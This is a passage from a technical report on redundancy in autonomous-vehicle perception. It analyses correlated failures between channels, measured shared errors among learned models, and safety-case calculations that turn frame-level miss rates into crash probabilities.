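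A correlation of 0.01 means roughly that one in 100 of a channel's failures has a cause that also makes the other channel fail. Such channels fail together 11 times as often as the simple calculation predicts, although most people would call them independent. A correlation of 0.6 is close to the lowest that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between small image classifiers they had built and trained separately.

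The error in the simple calculation grows as the channels improve. With p = 0.00001 and ρ still at 0.01, joint failures are about 1,000 times as frequent as p² suggests. Halving p then only halves the joint failure rate instead of quartering it. To get the full benefit of squaring, engineers need a correlation no larger than p.

### Why separately built versions fail together

Two teams that work in complete isolation can still produce correlated failures, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Eckhardt and Lee gave this explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985).

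Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version of a program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p. On any one input, two separately built versions do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, so the probability that two versions fail together is at least p², and it equals p² only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on 10% of those, and no version fails on anything else. Then p is 0.001, but two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times p². The correlation between their failures is about 0.1, even though the developers copied nothing from each other.

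The same reasoning applies to learned models if θ(x) is the probability that a newly trained model fails on image x. A distant dark car at dusk is hard for most camera-based detectors, whoever trained them.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). If the teams have to use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

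P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example above, if 1% of inputs are still hard for each method but no input is hard for both, the versions never fail together. If a tenth of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, they fail together with probability 0.00001, which is still ten times p².

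This is the theoretical argument for combining a camera with a radar, which has different weaknesses, instead of training a second camera model. But different methods help only to the extent that they tend to fail on different inputs, and the theory does not show which methods do.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's result. Proponents argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would compensate. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobby programmers. Masking credit relies on the same reasoning about voting and reliability.

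The researchers had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

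The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independence would predict about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a result far beyond that threshold.

Their tables can also be used to calculate how often two versions failed together. A single version failed in 702 of a million tests on average, and an average pair failed together in 13, which is 36 times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. A system that fails only when both its versions fail would thus have failed about 54 times less often than a single version, whereas the standard calculation, which assumes independence, gives a factor of 1,900.

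These figures may exaggerate the shared failures somewhat. Each test produced 241 results, and the researchers counted a version as failed if any one of these was wrong. Two versions could therefore fail on the same test in different ways, which a voter might detect.

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Several programmers calculated the angle at one of three points to determine whether the points lie on a straight line, but they checked only for 0° and forgot 180°. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

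Another shared mistake did much less damage. The researchers had given all the programmers a function that compares numbers with limited precision, so that rounding differences wouldn't look like disagreements. Four programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. Each of the four versions failed between 71 and 206 times as a result. More than one of them failed on the same test only eight times, so the number of shared faults is a poor measure of how often versions fail together.

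The common faults occurred in versions from both universities, so differences between the universities did not explain the pattern. Inexperience does not fully explain it either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small task, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it fails.

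Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The correlation of faults remained a debatable topic, according to a later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has returned now that language models can write many versions cheaply.

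### The data needed to prove independence

Redundancy is attractive to safety engineers partly because it appears to make testing affordable. Gottschalk and colleagues used German accident statistics to estimate how many labelled camera frames would be needed to show that a car's perception is safe enough. In their best case, a human driver causes one fatal accident in 250 million km. They require the automated car to be ten times safer and allow perception to cause half of the remaining risk, which leaves one fatal perception failure in 5 billion km. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about 15 billion km without such a failure. At one frame every 10 m, labelling the resulting 1.5 trillion frames would cost over €1 trillion.

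If two channels fail independently, each may fail far more often than the system as a whole. The permitted failure rate for the system is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per km, so each channel is allowed the square root of that, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 71,000 km. Testing then requires about 260,000 km per channel, or 52 million frames for the two together. A third independent channel reduces the total to 1.5 million frames.

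A correlation of 0.01 removes most of this saving. The term ρp now dominates, so a second channel reduces the system's failure rate by a factor of only about 100. The two channels need 37 billion frames, about 700 times as many as they would without the correlation. Three channels with similarly weak correlations need 5 billion.

The engineers therefore have to show that the correlation is low enough, which means no larger than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per km. Even if the true correlation is zero, a test with N samples gives an estimate that typically deviates from zero by 1/√N. To show that ρ is below the square root of the permitted failure rate, p_tol, the engineers need

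z/√N ≤ √p_tol, so N ≥ z²/p_tol

where z depends on the confidence level. Testing the whole system directly takes about 3/p_tol samples at 95% confidence, and z² is 2.7 at the level that Gottschalk and colleagues use. The two tests are almost the same size. This is no coincidence, because the evidence about correlation consists of joint failures, and a joint failure of both channels is a failure of the system.

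Engineers who run two channels and label only the frames on which they disagree can find single-channel failures with little effort. However, if both channels miss the same pedestrian, they agree, so the frame is never labelled. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments for a similar reason. In those experiments, an output counted as correct whenever both program versions produced it, so common errors could have been overlooked.

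In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that, at the failure rates life-critical systems require, experiments cannot justify the assumption that redundant versions of conventional software fail independently. They also argue that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom.

### Approximate independence

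Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, avoid the need for exact independence. They call two failures, r₁ and r₂, one-sided c-approximately independent if

P(r₁ and r₂) ≤ c · P(r₁) · P(r₂)

The channels fail together no more often than independent ones would if c = 1, but may do so up to ten times as often if c = 10.

The proposed system has three channels, based on different technologies, that vote on whether the current situation is dangerous. The vote is wrong only if at least two channels are wrong. Suppose each channel errs with probability at most p, and two channels err together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent with error probability p. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of a missed danger is at most 3cp². The same bound holds for false alarms, so the total is at most 6cp².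 The target is one such error in a billion hours of driving. The proposal is to test each channel separately for about 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole system for a billion.

This approach tolerates considerable dependence between channels. Each channel can be allowed to fail once in about 77,000 hours if c is 1, and once in about 775,000 hours if c is 100. Joint failures that are 100 times as frequent therefore require only ten times as much testing. For the average pair of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, c was about 36, which would require six times as much testing.

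However, c rises as the channels improve, because it equals about 1 + ρ/p, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For channels that each fail once in 77,000 hours, a correlation of 0.01 gives a c of about 775. Improving the channels to compensate raises c further, and if ρ stays at 0.01, the system meets its target only when each channel fails at most once in 60 million hours. The method therefore works only if engineers remove shared failures at least as fast as they remove the others.

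It remains to be shown that c is small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue this from the physics of the sensors but do not measure c. They point out that radar and camera have complementary weaknesses. Although fog affects both camera and lidar, they expect it to make the camera miss objects and the lidar report false ones, which count as different errors. They add that these false detections would make the car slow down, so even an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

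The argument is strongest for radar and camera. It is less convincing for lidar, because fog also weakens the signal from real objects, so camera and lidar can both miss a car. If fog made up 1% of driving time and caused all the misses of both channels, c would be 100 even if the two failed independently within the fog. The argument also covers only the sensors. Each channel may contain a learned model as well, and all three models may share a gap in their training data, such as the missing overturned trucks mentioned earlier. Mobileye, where the three researchers worked, has since announced two completely separate driving systems in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), but separate development does not close a gap that both sets of training data share.

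Confirming that c is low enough by counting shared errors in ordinary driving would take longer than testing the whole system. To meet the target, each pair of channels may make the same kind of error together only about once in 6 billion hours, whatever the value of c. Targeted tests are more practical. Driving all three channels through fog, glare and heavy rain could reveal within days that c is far too large for one of these conditions. But passing such tests supports a low c only for the conditions the engineers thought to include.

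## How often learned models fail on the same inputs

Engineers need to know how often two channels fail together before they can claim credit for the second one. Researchers have measured this for learned models mostly on small images, exam questions and programming tasks, and rarely on driving data. They also use several measures, which can rank the same models differently.

### Three measures of shared error

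Suppose three models classify the same 1,000 images of road users as car, truck, pedestrian or cyclist. Model A is wrong on 50 images, B on 40 and C on 200.

| Number of images | A and B | A and C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 930 | 775 |
| Only A wrong | 30 | 25 |
| Only the other model wrong | 20 | 175 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 25 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 12 | 5 |

The correlation of failures, ρ in the earlier formula ρp + p², is 0.42 for A and B and 0.17 for A and C, so C is the better partner for A by this measure. B is better by the second measure, the share of A's failures in which the other model also fails, which is 40% for B and 50% for C because C is wrong so often overall. The third measure, the share of joint errors in which both models give the same wrong answer, is 60% for A and B and 20% for A and C.

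For a yes-or-no vote, such as braking if either channel reports an obstacle, the most important measure is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. Multiplying it by A's miss rate gives the system's miss rate. The third measure adds no information here, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

Whether two models give the same wrong answer matters when a voter compares their labels. If both misclassify a cyclist, but one reports a pedestrian and the other a car, the comparison reveals the error. It misses the error only when the wrong labels match, which happens on 12 images for A and B and on five for A and C. The drawback of using C is that it disagrees with A on 220 images, while B disagrees with A on 58. In a two-out-of-three vote, two matching wrong answers outvote a right one, and three different answers leave no majority.

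Correlation is useful mainly for comparing pairs of models with similar error rates, because it cannot reach 1 when the rates differ a lot. Even if C failed on every image that A fails on, their correlation would be only 0.46.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that correlation ignores whether the wrong answers match. A related score, error consistency, rates two models as identical if both are always wrong, even if they never give the same answer. Their alternative is

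κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the models assign to each possible answer, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy.

### Small image classifiers

In early experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on tiny photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, design and method of setting initial weights. The correlation between the two networks' failures was 0.71 to 0.74 when they shared training images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they did not. Changing the design or the method of setting initial weights made almost no difference.

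The table compares pairs that differ only in whether they shared data. The last column follows from the other two through the exact formula, p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the average error rate. (The approximation ρp + p² is too rough for error rates this high.)

| Task and training data | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters, shared | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
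| Letters, separate | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, shared | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Photographs, separate | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |

Training the networks on separate data made their errors less correlated, but they were also less accurate. As a result, the networks failed together just as often on letters and more often on photographs.

The researchers also sorted the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For the least uncertain images, the correlation was 0.99 or higher, even with separate training data. For the most uncertain images, it fell to between 0.23 and 0.28 with separate data. So when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. This is a problem for fusion rules that give more weight to confident outputs. However, some of these apparent errors may come from mislabeled test images that both networks classified correctly.

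Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to make the two networks fail independently by penalising each for repeating the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. Even if they were fully independent, two networks that are each wrong 28% of the time would fail together on 7.8% of images, compared with 6.5% for the pair trained without a penalty.

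Giving the networks different inputs worked better. Five networks each received views of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and their average correlation was about 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that received identical images of letters. All five still failed together on about 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent and their accuracies the same. Training for independence brought no further improvement.

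Larger differences in training also seem to make networks less likely to fail on the same inputs. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of image models whose training differed by increasing amounts, from new initial weights to entirely different datasets. The more their training differed, the more often only one of the two was right.

The results on network design are less clear. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on 2,000 of the same type of tiny photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks (the usual design for images at the time) were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of simpler models such as logistic regression. Gottschalk and colleagues had only added one layer to a convolutional network, which may be why they saw no effect. Logistic regression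 would still be a poor backup for a car's camera, because it is far less accurate than a convolutional network.

These results apply only partly to cameras, radar and lidar. Two views of a digit differ less than a camera image and a radar echo do, so errors from real sensors could be less correlated. But real objects can be 80 m away or hidden behind a truck, which affects several sensors at once, and the digit experiments did not include such conditions. The networks were also wrong on roughly 10–30% of images, and nobody knows whether correlations measured at such error rates hold for a channel that fails once in 100,000 frames.

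### Camera and lidar detectors

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one detector that uses only cameras and one that uses only lidar on the same nuScenes recordings. For each of 187,544 annotated objects, they noted whether both detectors, one of them or neither found it. They did not calculate correlations, but these follow from their counts:

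| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Within 10 m, the lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed. It would have found 84% if the two detectors' errors were independent. Over all distances, it found only 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed.

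Part of the overall correlation comes from mixing near and far objects, since distant ones are hard for both detectors. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for software. Some correlation remains within each distance band, perhaps because some objects are partly hidden. The correlation is 0.49 for cars and 0.31 for pedestrians, which the camera more often finds when the lidar does not.

If the correlation stayed at 0.16 for much better detectors, a second channel would reduce misses only about sixfold, however rarely each channel failed. But the correlation could rise or fall as detectors eliminate the easily avoidable misses. The miss rates in this study are high partly because the count includes hidden and very distant objects, and because an object counts as missed if its reported box overlaps too little with the true one.

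The study also covers only single frames, so a tracker might bridge many of the joint misses. It does not cover radar or false detections, and it does not separate the results by weather. Cao and colleagues did not compare two camera detectors, so one cannot tell from the counts how much of the benefit comes from using a different sensor and how much from having a second model.

Some safety analyses test for independence statistically. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, proposes a chi-squared test for two perception channels. If the channels pass, the analysis multiplies their failure probabilities. For a two-by-two table of joint failures, the test statistic is Nρ², where N is the number of test images and ρ is the measured correlation, and it must exceed 3.84 to reject independence at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 images,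 the channels therefore pass if their measured correlation is below about 0.02. This is too lenient, because even a correlation of 0.01 can remove most of the benefit of a second channel.

### Shared errors among language models

There is far more data on language models, because developers have run hundreds of them on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Some of this agreement is expected, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest.

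On the second set, two models' errors matched more often if the models came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same base architecture (by 7.6 points). But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend.

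Such correlations limit the value of a large panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The nine were about as informative as two independent voters. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than independent voting would have achieved, and the best single model did at least as well as the panel. By a standard formula, n voters with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine voters are equivalent to two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of voters would be equivalent to only 2.3.

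Combining models from different families can make their errors less correlated without much reducing how often they fail on the same inputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true, using two kinds of simple classifier to extract the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

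The correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors. The rest would be expected by chance, given the models' error rates. Pairs of models accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false claims, so choosing accurate models mattered more than choosing models from different families. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues with separate training data suggest the same.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. This method revealed 5% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the setup. It cannot reveal cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

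A similar check might work for driving. If two channels both stop detecting a car for five frames and then both detect it again in the same lane, they almost certainly both missed it in between. Engineers could count such gaps without labelling every frame, but the count would leave out any object that both channels missed from beginning to end.

### Programs written by coding agents

Two studies from 2026 revisit N-version programming using programs written by AI models. They concern faults in finished code, not wrong outputs of a model at run time, so their results matter for masking mainly where developers use coding agents to write trackers, voters or fallback software for several channels.

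*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-defence experiment with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million further inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

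Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 68% never failed.

The averages overstate how much voting helped a typical program. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all single-program failures. The other 47 failed 173 times on average, so most of the drop in the average from 387 to 131 comes from outvoting that one program.

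Nearly all of the remaining failures seem to come from one shared fault. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs having this fault and failing on the same 419 inputs. A trio then fails on all 419 if it includes at least two of the 18, as 5,406 trios do. This gives an average of 131 failures per trio, which matches the reported average. Voting reduced the chance of having this fault only from 37.5% for a single program to 31% for a trio.

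The fault is that many programs needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs by several companies' agents. None of the 11 accepted programs by OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so picking the best agent would have worked better than voting among all the agents.

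Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They measured how often a program, or a majority vote of several, passed every test for a problem. Voting raised this from 88% for single programs to 90% with three and 91% with five. They then compared the improvement with what independent failures would have allowed:

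| Three programs that differ in | Share of the possible gain | Share if they have it in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 44% | 27% |
| Programming language | 44% | 37% |
| Prompt | 44% | 41% |

Changing the model therefore helped most, while changing the prompt barely helped. But no combination beat the best single model, which passed every test on 98% of problems after a basic screening of its programs.

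Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests, in contrast to the results of Kim and colleagues. Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, while Kim and colleagues counted matching answers among questions that both models got wrong. Stronger models could therefore fail together less often but still give the same wrong answer when they do.

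Failing on different tests is also weak evidence that programs have different faults. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying mistake. A shared mistake like this might look harmless in one test campaign but cause joint failures in the next.

### Causes of shared errors and the diversity that helps

**Inherent difficulty.** A second model that uses the same camera image has no more information about a distant or hidden object, however its developers train it. A different sensor may have more. Using different sensors or views is the form of diversity with the best measured support, because failures were only weakly correlated between camera and lidar at short range and between different views of digits. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one pair of driving detectors and a toy task.

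Training models on separate data lowers the correlation between their errors, but it has not been shown to reduce joint failures. If developers split one dataset in two, each model learns from fewer examples, and the loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit. Collecting a second dataset avoids that problem, but recordings from the same cities and seasons may well lack the same rare objects.

Two models that learn from the same wrong labels will repeat the same errors. If annotators consistently leave out pedestrians behind glass, both models may learn to ignore them, and a test set labelled under the same rules will not reveal it. Wrong test labels can also make shared errors look more common than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 language models gave the same "wrong" answer. Six of those questions had a wrong official answer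 or more than one correct option. Engineers should therefore check the labels of the joint failures before using a measured correlation.

Developers often start from a large pretrained network and adapt it to their task, so two suppliers may unknowingly build on the same one. Li and colleagues adapted several pretrained networks to four image tasks and found that those that made many errors on one task tended to make many on the others. They compared overall error rates, not failures on the same input, so their results do not show how often two adapted detectors would miss the same pedestrian. Kim and colleagues' finding that language models with the same architecture agree more often is more relevant, but these studies give no comparable figure for driving.

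*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not help when one disturbance affects several sensors, or when software delays or freezes the data before fusion. Using different models does not help if they all receive the same late image. Radar should help in fog, for the physical reasons given earlier, but none of the studies covered here measured how often radar, lidar and camera detectors fail together in fog, heavy rain or snow, so a safety case that relies on radar in such weather needs its own measurements.

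## From missed frames to crash probability in a safety case

Developers test a detector one frame at a time, but a crash usually takes a series of errors in a situation where they matter. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), leading image classifiers are wrong on about 1% of images in a standard test, whereas a classifier that fails once in 100 million images would still be unusable in a car with an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion. This comparison doesn't account for masking. Two published methods do, one mainly by including tracking and the other by including traffic situations in which a missed detection does no harm.

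### The ISCaP template

Salay and colleagues call their method the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It is a template for the part of a safety case that connects a vehicle's crash rate with the error rate of one perception component. An analyst first lists hazardous patterns of errors, such as missing a stopped car for long enough to interrupt braking. For each pattern, the template splits the crash probability into three factors:

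P(crash) = P(situation) × P(pattern | situation) × P(crash | situation and pattern)

The vertical bar means "given". P(situation) is the exposure, or how often the vehicle gets into a situation where the errors could cause a crash.

The analyst adds up the results for all patterns, plus an allowance for unlisted ones. Salay and colleagues suggest taking this allowance from a US list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%. But the list describes crashes by human drivers, so it may omit situations that are difficult only for software, such as the pickup towed backwards that two Waymo cars hit.

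The template splits P(pattern | situation) by conditions that affect perception, such as crowded scenes. For each condition, a "linking expression" gives the probability of the whole pattern from the miss rate in single frames. This expression includes the credit for tracking.

### The stopped-car calculation

The worked example is the stopped car described earlier, in which a crash requires at least 14 missed frames (nine before the tracker drops the car and five more without braking). Braking gently from 40 km/h to a standstill takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. Salay and colleagues treat an approach as hazardous if the detector misses the car in at least 14 of these frames, in any order.

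They tested PointPillars, a lidar detector, on frames from the KITTI dataset that showed a car ahead:

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

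The probabilities of 14 misses come from the binomial formula, which assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame:

P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

Here p is the upper bound on the miss rate, and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Weighting the two results by the shares of scenes gives a combined probability of 0.0001 per approach.

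Salay and colleagues estimate exposure by assuming a stopped car at every junction, with junctions 500 m apart. The vehicle covers 1.11 m per frame, so about 0.0022 of all frames are the last in an approach to a stopped car. They also assume that every approach with 14 misses ends in a crash. The product of the three factors is 0.00000022.

This figure is a probability per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, it allows one crash every 126 hours, while human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours, according to *MTBF Model for AVs*. The case study illustrates the method but would not justify putting the vehicle on the road.

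Crowded scenes account for 89% of the combined probability, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them, because the sample was small, with only three misses in 67 frames. The researchers also used an approximation that sets the upper bound too low when there are so few misses. An exact calculation raises the bound from 11% to about 15% and the combined probability from 0.0001 to about 0.0016. Testing more crowded frames would solve this problem.

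The count of 14 is also questionable because it assumes that braking resumes as soon as the detector finds the car again. If the tracker needs three detections to confirm the car, about 11 misses are enough, and the probability for uncrowded scenes is 80 times higher. The late braking in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* had a similar cause.

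### How much of the credit depends on independence

Counting misses regardless of order is very cautious when they are independent, because scattered misses never make the tracker drop the car, but it is no longer cautious when misses come in long runs. The following table uses the two-state Markov chain described earlier to vary only how the misses cluster, keeping the miss rate at 6.7%.

| Clustering of misses | At least 14 of 55 frames missed | At least 14 missed in a row |
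| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 700 trillion |
| Average gap of 2 frames | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Average gap of 10 frames | 1 in 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Worst possible clustering | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

The last row does not depend on a model. At a miss rate of 6.7%, the detector misses an average of 3.7 of the 55 frames in a hazardous approach. At most 3.7/14, or 26%, of these approaches can therefore have 14 or more misses. The share reaches this maximum if every approach with any misses has exactly 14.

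Even when gaps average only two frames, 14 misses are more than 800 times as likely as they would be if misses were independent. Motro and Ghosh assumed roughly this persistence in their example of the distant dark car. They also worked with KITTI and describe detections at nearby timesteps as highly correlated.

The same calculation shows how much tracking relaxes the requirement on the detector. Suppose that at most one approach in 10,000 may include 14 misses. With independent errors, the detector may miss about 8% of frames. Under the worst possible clustering, it may miss only 0.0025%, or one frame in 39,000. Without a tracker, five misses would be enough for a crash, and the limits would be about 0.8% with independent errors and 0.0009% under the worst possible clustering. So the tracker relaxes the requirement by a factor of about 10 if misses are independent, but only by 2.8 in the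 worst case. Assuming independence has a much larger effect, relaxing the requirement by a factor of more than 3,000 with the tracker in place.

### Cars that the detector never finds

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it is reasonable to assume misses in different frames are independent only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, they expect it to miss that car in all later frames too.

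If this applied to one stopped car in 10,000, these cars alone would produce the hazardous pattern with a probability of 0.0001 per approach, which equals the entire combined bound. They would add only 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate. A test with about 1,500 frames has at most a 14% chance of including one of these cars, and if it did, the car would be only one more miss among about 80.

The test results are equally compatible with a much worse case, in which the detector would never find the roughly 80 cars it missed. About 5% of approaches would then end in a crash. A test on single frames cannot distinguish this from a case in which the detector misses each car at random in 5% of frames.

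*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if a neural network detects it in at least six. The permitted probability of failing to confirm a sign is 0.0002. By the binomial formula, a network that misses the sign in 10% of images meets this target, with a failure probability of 0.00005.

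But a network that misses the same 10% of signs in every frame and always detects the rest also has a miss rate of 10%. The system would then fail at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, and argues that engineers may use the formula to set requirements but not to verify them. Verification requires realistic image sequences. This is sound as long as engineers also verify the 0.0002 target itself, which takes about 15,000 encounters with different signs and no failures for 95% confidence. After such a test, they no longer need the 10% figure to show that the system is safe, though it remains a useful goal for developers.

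### Possible repairs

Salay and colleagues propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars. If a is the share of unusual cars and m is the probability that the detector misses such a car throughout the approach, then

P(pattern) = (1 − a) × P(pattern | typical car) + a × m

If one car in 1,000 is unusual and the detector never finds a tenth of those, the second term is 0.0001. But engineers can estimate a and m only for the kinds of unusual car they have thought of, and a car that is hard for a detector to find may look ordinary to people. The car in Motro and Ghosh's example was black and far away, and they suspect that its paint absorbed the laser light.

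Testing on whole approaches removes the need for the linking expression. Engineers count each approach to a stopped car as one sample and record whether the detector produces 14 misses during it. To show at 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one approach in 10,000, they need about 30,000 approaches to different stopped cars with no such failure. With one stopped car every 500 m, that is 15,000 km of driving, which is feasible. But matching the human figure of one severe accident in 130,000 hours would allow only about one failure in 10 million approaches, and demonstrating that would take about 31 million approaches without a failure.

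Engineers could instead keep the frame-level test, measure how long detection gaps last, and model them with a Markov chain whose average gap is longer than the one they measured. But this kind of chain makes very long gaps extremely rare. With an average gap of ten frames, only about one in 34,000 lasts ten seconds or more. A real detector may miss an unusual car for as long as it is in view, so a cautious model needs a separate group of objects that the detector hardly ever finds.

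*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reused the ISCaP case with a camera detector and a different dataset. It counts any single miss as hazardous, so it claims no credit for tracking and uses the single-frame miss rate, 23.2%, as the probability of the whole hazardous pattern. With the same exposure as before, the crash probability is 0.00051 per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour.

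This is not a safe upper limit, although it looks very pessimistic. At a miss rate of 23.2%, the detector misses almost 13 of 55 frames on average, so up to 91% of approaches could include 14 or more misses. The original binomial formula gives about 40%. An analyst who wants to claim no credit for tracking should assume that a single miss causes a crash and calculate how many approaches include at least one.

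### Credit for harmless situations

*MTBF Model for AVs*, by researchers at Intel and Mobileye, takes a different approach. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. The model calculates

collision rate = Σ (share of driving time × error rate × probability of a dangerous situation)

where the sum runs over several speed ranges. The paper calls the effect of harmless situations masking too. By the strict definition it is not, but it reduces the required accuracy in the same way.

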